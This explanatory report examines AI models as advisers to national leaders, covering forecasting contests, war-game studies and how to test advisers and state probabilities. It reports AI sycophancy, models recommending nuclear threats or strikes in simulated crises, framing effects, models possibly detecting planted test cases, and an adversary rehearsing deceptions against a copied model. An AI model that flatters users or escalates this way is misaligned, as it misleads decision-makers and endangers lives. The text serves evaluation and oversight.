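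Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, that the gap had shrunk to −0.26 by the summer season, far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). The best people still outscored the best bots individually, with four professionals ahead of every bot and six in the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Adding bots to the team improved its score only up to a point, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

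People have also lost ground in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot led the summer contest and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company but had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

An ordinary chatbot will probably do somewhat worse than these results, because the winners are mostly specialised systems with their own procedures for searching and combining forecasts. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimated in November that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind them. The rankings are also based on overall scores, so a bot that is very good at separating events that happen from those that don't could rank highly even if the events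 it rates at 90% happen only 80% of the time.

Leaders also ask different kinds of question, often wanting conditional forecasts, such as how a rival would respond to a blockade. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the tasks on which researchers still have to find out how well AI does. They are hard to score because a government that does not impose the blockade never learns whether the forecast was right. Good scores on routine questions also do not establish how well a model would forecast rare catastrophes, which tournaments hardly ever include.

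### Sycophancy and the wording of questions

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes that the people who judge a model's answers during training prefer answers that agree with them. This preference contributes to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user.

A leader with a sycophantic adviser risks counting one opinion twice. Suppose a president thinks a rival is 60% likely to be bluffing, asks a model, and gets the answer that the rival is bluffing. If the model is four times as likely to give this answer when the rival is bluffing as when the rival is not, the president's probability should rise to about 86% (0.6 × 4 / (0.6 × 4 + 0.4)). If the model would have agreed with the president whatever the truth, the probability should stay at 60%.

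Officials can test for sycophancy before the president sees an answer. They would give the model the same evidence in separate conversations, some with no opinion, some adding "I think they are bluffing" and some adding "I think they will attack". They would need to run each version many times to avoid mistaking random variation for sycophancy. The model might put the chance of an attack at 40% on average in the neutral version, 25% when the user expects a bluff, and 60% when the user expects an attack, a difference of 35 percentage points between the two opinions. The added sentence should contain no reasons, because a model ought to change its estimate when a user supplies real evidence. Asking the model whether it was trying to please the president would not be enough, because a model's written reasoning does not reliably show why it reached its answer.

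The way a user describes a situation can sway a model even if the user expresses no opinion. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to their crisis scenarios stating that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or strike rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. Some increase may be reasonable, since a threat to a state's survival is relevant. But an official who writes "existential" into a prompt out of habit may get more aggressive advice.

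The country that the model advised made a larger difference. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States, although the scenarios were otherwise identical. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and the models sometimes cited those doctrines. They also mention Touchent's finding that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. That difference is harder to defend, because the choice of language is no evidence about what a country should do.

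### War games and nuclear crises

Forecasts can be checked against what happens, but advice such as "threaten a strike" has no agreed right answer, so researchers have mostly studied what models recommend or do in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five ordinary language models act in simulated conflicts. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies with much more capable ones.

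*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, describes 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against itself. In each game, the players led two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and a fear of a first strike. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

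In 95% of the games, at least one side reached tactical nuclear use, meaning attacks on military targets with smaller nuclear weapons. Claude reached this level in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the software made its already severe choices more extreme. The software sometimes did this to simulate accidents. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

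The 95% figure may overstate how often models used nuclear weapons. Payne placed threats of large-scale strategic strikes higher on the scale than tactical strikes, so a game in which a model only made such a threat counts towards the 95%. The rules also rewarded aggression. The models could see the territorial balance, the side that chose the more forceful action gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game outright.

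GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on time limits. In scenarios without a deadline, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games and lost every game against the other two models. In scenarios with a deadline, it always reached that level and won 75% of games against them. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of other differences between the scenarios. Even so, an official who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it far more restrained than it was with them.

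The models also had to predict each other's moves, which is closer to an intelligence adviser's work. Their predictions were often good but failed at some decisive moments. On the eleventh turn of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a possible sign of weakening resolve. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won. Israeli military intelligence had similarly grown more confident after Egypt appeared to prepare for war in the spring of 1973 but did not attack.

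Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, obtained much milder results. Their 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, each asked for a single recommendation and awarded no points for winning. Each of the eight models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers about escalation. They recommended nuclear threats much more often, and the combined share for threats and use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Giving consistent answers did not guarantee restraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model across repeated runs, and it recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, though it also recommended no escalation most often.

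Payne's results differ partly because he counted games instead of single choices. His games had about 31 choices each, counting both sides. If a model chose nuclear use 2% of the time and each choice were independent, about 47% of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹). The remaining gap is large and could come from the rules, the scenarios or the choice of models.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that AI models escalate in war games because of the games' rules. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, and let them set their own aims and describe any move they liked. The states avoided war, even after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that state to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. Other analysts blame the texts that models learn from,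 which feature coercion and nuclear strategy heavily. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right. The result is useful to a leader's staff either way, because asking a model how to win may produce very different advice from asking how to end a crisis.

### Do these simulations resemble real advice?

These tests used ordinary commercial or downloadable models, without the secret reports, special instructions and human reviewers that a government system might have. The countries were often invented, and the models' choices had no real consequences. Multiple-choice tests also leave out much of what a real adviser would suggest. When Jensen and colleagues added a "none of the above" option to a sample of their prompts, models chose it in 19% of the answers about escalation and 39% of the other answers. The models often combined the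 listed options or attached conditions to them, for example by proposing diplomacy backed by pressure. Jensen and colleagues accept that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from those they tested.

These are good reasons not to treat the percentages as predictions of what an AI adviser would recommend in a real crisis, but they are weaker reasons to dismiss the models' inconsistency. The artificial setting does not explain why a model given exactly the same information might recommend a nuclear threat in one run and restraint in the next. Some leaders also use unadapted models, as President Trump reportedly did when he questioned Grok about Venezuela. A ministry that has adapted a model can check whether the results apply to it by running the same tests on its own system, with its own instructions and documents.

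Passing such tests would not show that the system is safe. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that war games can expose a model's failures but cannot by themselves justify using it for planning or crisis response. He also warns about games in which language models both play the countries and decide the results of their moves. A model's error about how an enemy would react could then affect the game's outcome, and officials might learn the wrong lesson from it.

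These studies don't establish that current models are more aggressive than human advisers. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with humans, but the models were from 2024. Payne's games had no human players, and Jensen and colleagues had no experts answer their scenarios. League and Dawson point out that war games encourage players to act, so people may escalate more readily in them too. A government could test whether a model's advice is more dangerous than what its leader would otherwise hear by having officials and officers answer the same questions under the same rules as the model.

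## Why a good track record says little about rare catastrophes

Suppose a government tests an AI adviser on 100 past decisions and finds no serious errors. An adviser that makes a serious error in one case in ten would almost certainly have failed this test, but one that makes a serious error in one case in 100 would have a 37% chance of passing (0.99¹⁰⁰). If a single error could start a war, officials need to know whether the error rate is nearer 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, and a test of 100 cases with no serious errors provides little evidence of which it is.

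### The rule of three

Surgeons face the same problem when no patient has yet died from an operation. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommends a rule that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If none of n cases ended in failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If the failure rate is r and the cases are independent, the chance of n cases without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

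(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation works well above about 30 cases, and even for 20 it gives 15% instead of the exact 14%. To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, we therefore need about 3,000 cases without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure.

Eypasch applied the rule to published reports of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from damage to a major blood vessel. Depending on the report, the true rate of these outcomes could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. Rarer events require many more trials without a failure. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* describes a RAND Corporation calculation that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a failure to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100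 million miles. In the RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence.

The upper limit is a worst case that fits the record, and the true rate may be far lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such limits to be conservative can backfire in later decisions. A leader who took 14% as the probability that the next crisis would end in nuclear war might take a drastic step to avoid a war that was much less likely than that. Winkler and colleagues recommend combining the record with whatever else is known about the risk. With few cases, the resulting estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. After 20 clean cases, two standard starting assumptions meant to reflect no prior knowledge give estimates of 4.5% and 2.4%.

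### How few crises there are to learn from

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) uses a dataset of the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. If an adviser had assessed all 95 without a serious error, the upper limit on its rate of serious errors would still be about 3%. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, so at that rate another 3,000 would take over 5,700 years.

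Confrontations between nuclear powers are rarer still. If a historian counts 20 of them, none of which ended in nuclear war, the upper limit on the chance of nuclear war is 14% per crisis. The historian could enlarge the sample by adding less serious crises, but they would be less like the one that worries the president. Even the record of past crises is open to revision. Brecher, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2025) changed some entries on earlier crises in *Version 16* of their International Crisis Behavior dataset after reviewing how consistently researchers had coded them.

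Nearly all of these crises happened before current AI models existed. Officials can ask a model to assess old crises, but its training data probably includes how they ended.

### Why the next case may be different

The rule of three assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods for monitoring drug safety, notes that analysts can also apply the rule to subgroups of patients. Leaders can do the same with subgroups of an AI adviser's assessments. If a model has made no serious error in 3,000 assessments, but only 30 of them concerned military crises, the upper limit on its rate of serious error is 0.1% overall and about 10% for crises.

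Officials can most easily score a model's answers to questions that are clearly settled within a few months, which is also why forecasting contests favour such questions. An irreversible decision more often depends on a ruler's private intentions or on a situation without precedent. A model's record also becomes less relevant to its next answer if a developer updates the model or an official rewrites its instructions. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* makes a similar point about cars, noting that all of a car's past mileage is certain to be relevant only if nothing has changed.

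An adversary may deliberately make the next case different from past ones, as Egypt did in 1973 when it massed its forces under cover of an exercise. An adversary with a copy of a ministry's AI model could rehearse its deception. Suppose the model fails to detect 1 in 1,000 deceptive deployments. If the adversary tries 1,000 independent deceptions on the copy, there is a 63% chance that at least one will work (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The adversary can then use that one, and the model's low error rate on ordinary cases would be almost irrelevant. The ministry can make such rehearsals less useful by hiding its secret sources and the instructions it gives the model. An invading army also has to move fuel, ammunition and bridging equipment, which is hard to disguise.

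### When the argument itself is wrong

An adviser without a useful record can still argue that a catastrophe is very unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the resulting probability applies only if the argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

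P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the figure that an assessment usually gives. Suppose an AI assessment puts the risk that a strike will lead to nuclear retaliation at one in a million. Officials think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is seriously flawed, and that the risk would be 1 in 100 if so:

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

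The total risk is about 11 in a million, eleven times the stated risk. The possibility of a flaw accounts for 10 of those 11. If the model lowered its estimate to one in a billion using the same argument, the total would still be about 10 in a million.

This correction barely changes moderate probabilities. With the same chance of a flaw, a stated risk of 30% would change by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an argument can lower a probability as well as raise it, but when the stated risk is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. By the same reasoning, officials should lower an estimate that an enemy attack is 99.9999% certain.

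Very small probabilities therefore deserve suspicion, whether they come from a person or a language model. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that confident that a piece of reasoning contains no mistake, yet a language model can output such a number as easily as any other.

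Critics object that this reasoning would forbid almost everything, since no argument for safety is certain. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a version of this objection called "Pascal's mugging", in which someone controls other people's choices by describing a terrible but extremely improbable outcome. Ord and colleagues reply that dropping a pencil could conceivably destroy the world, but so could not dropping it, and the two possibilities cancel out. Leaders' options rarely balance so neatly, but leaders can apply the correction to the safety assessment of every option, including waiting.

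Ord and colleagues also allow for the chance that their own argument is wrong. If there were a 90% chance that it is wrong and that officials should take stated risks at face value, the estimate in the example would still be about 2 in a million (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11), twice the stated figure.

### Where the numbers could come from

Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is flawed by looking at how often similar work goes wrong. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are not important enough to retract, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher. In hospitals, where arithmetic mistakes can kill, 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dose error. In a sample of statistical results from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about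 11% contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. In a political assessment, the theory might be that rulers avoid wars they expect to lose. The model would apply this theory to a particular ruler and what that ruler knows about the balance of forces. The calculation would combine the evidence into a probability. An error in any of these can ruin the result, and small chances of error add up over many steps. One safety analysis for a particle collider needed about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had about a 0.3% chance of containing one. That is far higher than the risk the analysis was meant to establish, which was two in a billion per year.

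A ministry could estimate how often its own AI assessments are seriously flawed by asking auditors to re-examine a random sample. If 6 out of 200 had flaws serious enough to overturn their conclusions, the estimated chance of a flaw would be 3%, 30 times the figure in the example. If the risk of catastrophe given a flaw were 1 in 100, the total risk would be about 300 in a million, even if the model's estimate was one in a million. The auditors would miss some flaws, so the true rate could be higher.

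The risk if the argument is flawed is harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that they have "very little idea" of its value in their own example, the Large Hadron Collider. A reasonable starting point is what officials would have believed without seeing the assessment. They could take the base rate of retaliation in comparable confrontations and adjust it for what they know independently of it.

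A flawed argument can still have a correct conclusion. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety case for the collider at Brookhaven in New York, which had already run for five years. The case relied on the fact that the Earth had survived natural particle collisions, but people can only observe a planet that has survived. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the earlier limit.

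### Castle Bravo

Ord and colleagues' main example of a flawed model comes from Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists predicted an explosion of 6 to 7 megatons, but it reached 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Ord and colleagues repeat the usual explanation, that the designers had neglected reactions in lithium-7, which was part of the fuel.

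Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say this explanation is false. Scientists at Los Alamos recalculated the explosion with modern software and found that lithium-7 had contributed little to it. A colleague at the Livermore laboratory got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect other faults in the original calculations but think the real reason may never be fully understood. The prediction for Castle Bravo was still badly wrong. Experts also repeated the wrong diagnosis of the error for decades, which suggests that counting past errors by type is unreliable.

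The planners had used an upper limit as well as their best estimate. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history published by the US Defense Department, write that Los Alamos had calculated this limit as 15 megatons and sent the figure to the test's scientific leaders in February. The planners prepared for the maximum yield when protecting people and for the most probable yield when protecting equipment. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, kept aircraft at a distance suited to an even larger explosion, which may have saved lives.

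Despite this caution, about 665 islanders received excessive radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have reached inhabited atolls even at the predicted yield, because cloud size depends only weakly on yield. The device stood on a coral reef, and the explosion threw up large particles that fell quickly. The winds also differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees, a normal forecasting error. The planners had allowed for an unexpectedly large explosion, but their fallout predictions left too little room for error.

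### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986 because a seal in one of its booster rockets failed, killing all seven people aboard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. He remarked that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

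The shuttle's 24 successful flights could not settle the disagreement, because they only put an upper limit of about 12% on the chance of losing a shuttle on each flight. Even if the engineers were right, NASA had a 79% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss. NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been less than one in a million.

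Better evidence was available before the accident. Of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had not carried people. The engineers' estimate also involved judgment, since there had not been thousands of shuttle flights. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that rough expert estimates like this are unavoidable when people must choose and doing nothing is one of the options.

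Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals, called O-rings, on several of the successful flights, which was a warning sign. On one flight, the erosion had reached a third of the ring's radius. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials spoke of a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all, and that nobody understood why the damage varied.

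An AI adviser can have near misses too. A model might correctly predict that a rival will back down, but only because it has confused the rival's foreign minister with someone else. Officials who score only the outcome would record a success and miss a fault that could cause a disaster next time. They would find the fault if they also read the model's reasoning.

### The objection that trust cannot be calibrated

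So far we have assumed that an assessment is either right or wrong, even if nobody can find out which in time. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that trust calibration does not suit many real decisions. They distinguish "small-world" problems, in which the options and possible outcomes are known, from "large-world" problems, in which even the goals may be unclear.

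In one example, a hiker facing a storm asks an AI tool which of two paths to take. It recommends the left one because it is shorter, which is true. But that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker was right to trust the tool's answer about distance, but that trust didn't help them decide whether distance was what mattered or whether to turn back.

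Benk and Sokol argue that calibrating trust requires someone who can judge which answers were correct, and that open-ended decisions usually have no one who can. The standard of success must also stay the same, but an AI adviser may change its user's beliefs, preferences or goals. Finally, someone must already have identified the relevant options and consequences, which is often the hardest part of the decision.

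A president might ask an AI model which of three possible strikes on a nuclear plant carries the least risk. The model could answer accurately without anyone asking whether negotiation would work better. Over several days of discussion, the president's aim might shift from delaying the weapons programme to bringing down the government. If the strike then brought down the government but sped up the programme, the president might call the advice a success, even though it had failed by the original aim.

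Benk and Sokol also point out that following an adviser is only one way of dealing with uncertainty. People can follow a rule they adopted earlier, or take small steps and see what happens. Guo and colleagues take a rival approach, defining appropriate reliance by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has known preferences and updates beliefs rationally. Benk and Sokol reply that this works only once someone has settled what the decision is about. They claim that researchers apply trust calibration too widely, not that trust is irrelevant.

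Their objection is strongest against AI recommendations, because a question like "Should we strike?" has no answer that everybody would accept afterwards. It is weaker against assessments of fact, such as whether a rival has missiles within range of our bases, which have a correct answer even if it is secret. Many assessments for leaders are of fact, and most large decisions depend on several of them.

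### Checking the parts of an assessment

Officials can often check parts of an assessment even when they cannot check its conclusion. They can confirm that a cited report exists and supports the claim, and ask specialists to verify individual facts. These checks would catch an invented source or a change from "could produce" to "confirms", as in the British dossier on Iraq. They would miss a bad inference from accurate facts, like the one that led Israeli analysts to rate war improbable in October 1973.

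Near-term predictions can test the inference itself. Suppose officials think an invasion is 50% likely, and the model predicts that an army preparing to invade would move field hospitals to the border within a week. The officials judge this move 90% likely if an invasion is coming and 30% likely if the army is only exercising. The probability of invasion then rises to 75% if the hospitals move and falls to about 13% if they don't. A prediction that would come true in either case, such as continued hostile broadcasts, is useless as a test.

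Ord and colleagues suggest checking a model of rare disasters against smaller, more common ones. If a model implies that border guards will exchange fire once in ten years, and they do so three times in the first year, its low estimate for a full war deserves less confidence. An accurate forecast of skirmishes would be weaker evidence for the war estimate than this failure is against it, because the model could still be wrong about what turns a skirmish into a war.

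Officials can also plant test cases with known answers among the model's ordinary work. One file might contain a forged message, and another might have too little evidence for a firm conclusion. Sixty cases without an error would give an upper limit of 5% on the error rate for cases of that kind. A model can work through 3,000 cases quickly, unlike a human analyst, but 3,000 variations on ten basic deceptions are not 3,000 independent tests. The model may also detect that the cases are artificial, and an adversary may invent a deception that the tests don't cover.

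Such checks can still reduce the risk. If they lowered the chance of a serious flaw in the earlier example from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, the total risk would fall from 11 to 3 in a million. Accepting even one obvious forgery would expose a weak adviser, but many correct answers would not prove a strong one safe, because it could still have a rare fault.

Checking facts and predictions does not address Benk and Sokol's point about changing goals. A leader can partly address it by writing down the aims of a decision before consulting the model and checking afterwards whether they have changed. A change might mean that the model drew attention to something important, or that it steered the leader towards a worse goal. Colleagues cannot tell which from the written record alone, but they can use it to question the change before the leader acts.

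## Stating probability and confidence to policymakers

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states was "a serious possibility" that year. A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had agreed the wording, what odds the phrase meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the planner, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He found this more disturbing than the planner's mistake, because the board had spent months agreeing on sentences that its members understood differently.

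Ten years later, vague wording may have misled a president. John F. Kennedy had asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers, to evaluate a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) retells the story from Peter Wyden's history of the invasion. The chiefs privately put the probability of success at about 30%, but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who drafted the report, expected readers to understand this as "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable and approved the invasion, which failed. In 1977 Gray still regretted not insisting on figures. Kennedy might have gone ahead even if the report had said 30%, but he would have known what his advisers believed.

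### Fixed scales of words

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to solve the problem by giving each phrase a numerical meaning. They began with eleven phrases but decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions, and cut the list to five. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12. "Chances about even", "probably not" and "almost certainly not" stood for roughly 50%, 30% and 7%.

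Kent wanted analysts to use "possible" only for important events to which they could not assign any odds, and never to strengthen or weaken it with another word, as "serious possibility" does. Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought he was giving ordinary language a false precision. Others laughed at his table of words and odds or ignored it, and he gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary.

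American intelligence analysts now have an official scale for stating probability, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The British government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment issues a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick.

| US terms | US range | British term | Approximate British range |
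|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
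| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

The scales differ most near the middle. An American analyst who thinks an attack is 42% likely should call it "unlikely", whereas a British analyst should call it "a realistic possibility", a phrase Kent's rule would have forbidden. The British scale also leaves gaps, so an analyst whose estimate is 22% has to choose between two terms.

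Neither scale separates a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk. The American scale starts at 1%, and the lowest British term covers everything up to about 5%, so an analyst would probably write "remote" for both. If a million lives are at stake, the expected loss is 10,000 lives at 1% and 100 at 0.01%. A leader who reads only "remote" cannot tell which risk the analyst meant, and may ignore the larger one or take drastic action against the smaller one.

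Writing "about 1 in 10,000" would solve the wording problem, but analysts would still need evidence for the figure, and ordinary forecasting scores provide very little. If the true risk is 0.01% and a forecaster says 1%, the hundredfold error worsens the expected Brier score by only about 0.0001 ((0.01 − 0.0001)²). A forecaster could therefore have an excellent score without being able to tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk.

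### The case for numbers

For more ordinary probabilities, researchers can measure how much information forecasts lose when words replace percentages. Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts from a tournament held between 2011 and 2015, in which 1,832 people answered 380 questions on matters such as elections, Chinese growth and North Korean nuclear tests. The researchers replaced each percentage with the midpoint of the range that a verbal term would cover and recalculated the Brier scores.

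They tried scales with different degrees of vagueness. The most precise used the seven terms of Directive 203. A three-level scale represented "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, which analysts often use as if they were probabilities. A two-level scale represented phrases such as "we judge", which indicate only that the analyst thinks a statement is probably true. The table shows how much the average error increased.

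| Forecasters | Seven official terms | Three levels | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters lost the most accuracy from rounding, in percentage terms, because their errors were small to begin with. If a forecaster gives 97% to an event that happens, the Brier score is 0.0009. Rounding the forecast to 83%, the midpoint of the top third of the scale, raises the score to about 0.028, 31 times as large. A few questions like this can inflate an average, but even the median loss for superforecasters was 55% with three levels and 142% with two.

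These results are a strong argument against using "we judge", but only a weak one against the official American scale, which reduced the typical forecaster's accuracy by less than 1%. The forecasters were volunteers, and their questions closed an average of 76 days after the forecasts, so the results may not apply to forecasts for the next decade or to hidden facts such as whether a country has a weapons programme.

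However, the calculation assumes that readers interpret each term correctly, and they often do not. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a CIA survey from Kent's time that found general agreement about "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions. Official definitions have not solved this problem. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) describes scales that the researchers built from the meanings people already attach to the words. Readers understood these better than the scales that the US National Intelligence Council and British Defence Intelligence were using. Putting a number beside the word would mean readers didn't have to remember any scale.

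### The case against numbers

Many intelligence officials think a percentage makes a guess look like a measurement. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading intelligence textbook, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". The National Intelligence Council said in 2007 that it avoided numbers because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". In 2015, the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to use percentages for likelihood in their reports.

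Decision theorists reply that a probability can describe a belief without measuring anything else. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, explain this with a choice of bets. An analyst can win a prize if a foreign ruler falls this year, or win the same prize by drawing a red marble from an urn in which 30 of the 100 marbles are red. If the analyst prefers to bet on the ruler's fall, they must think it at least 30% likely. We can find the analyst's probability by changing the number of red marbles until they have no preference between the bets. This method works for any question, but it does not show that the belief has a good basis.

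Analysts also worry that giving numbers will expose them to blame. If an analyst writes that a coup is "unlikely" and it happens, the analyst can claim to have left room for it. That is harder to claim after writing "15%", although one coup does not show that 15% was wrong. Analysts who fear criticism might move their estimates towards 50%. But recorded numbers would also let an agency check how accurate its analysts are over many forecasts, which is one reason for leaders to want them.

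Finally, leaders may not want numbers or may misuse them. Isaksen and McNaught interviewed ten senior Norwegian officers for *Uncertainty handling in estimative intelligence*, and most preferred to receive probabilities in words. Critics fear that leaders who get numbers will mistake them for scientific findings, and so act too readily or stop looking for more evidence.

### Experiments with national security officials

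Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested these fears on 407 military officers and civilian officials attending two American military colleges, and on about 3,000 members of the public. In their first experiment, some participants read probabilities in words and others read the equivalent percentages. At one college, 208 officials considered a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help another country's forces fight insurgents. At the other, 199 officials considered only the hostage rescue. Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they supported acting and how strongly they supported waiting for more information.

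In the hostage scenario, officials were more cautious when probabilities were given as percentages instead of words. Among the 199 officials, average support for the rescue was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The public also became more cautious. But among the 208 officials who saw all three scenarios, the overall difference in support for acting was only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance, so the evidence that numbers make officials more cautious comes mainly from the hostage scenario.

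That scenario may be unusual because success depends on two uncertain things both going well. Participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be in the compound and that soldiers were "very likely" to bring them out alive if so, which sounds encouraging. In numbers, the probabilities were 65% and 80%, which multiply to a 52% chance of a successful rescue. Readers who worked this out had a good reason to hesitate. Friedman and colleagues did not establish whether participants were weighing the risk more carefully or simply disliked basing decisions on figures. Caution is not always right, since the hostages might die during a delay.

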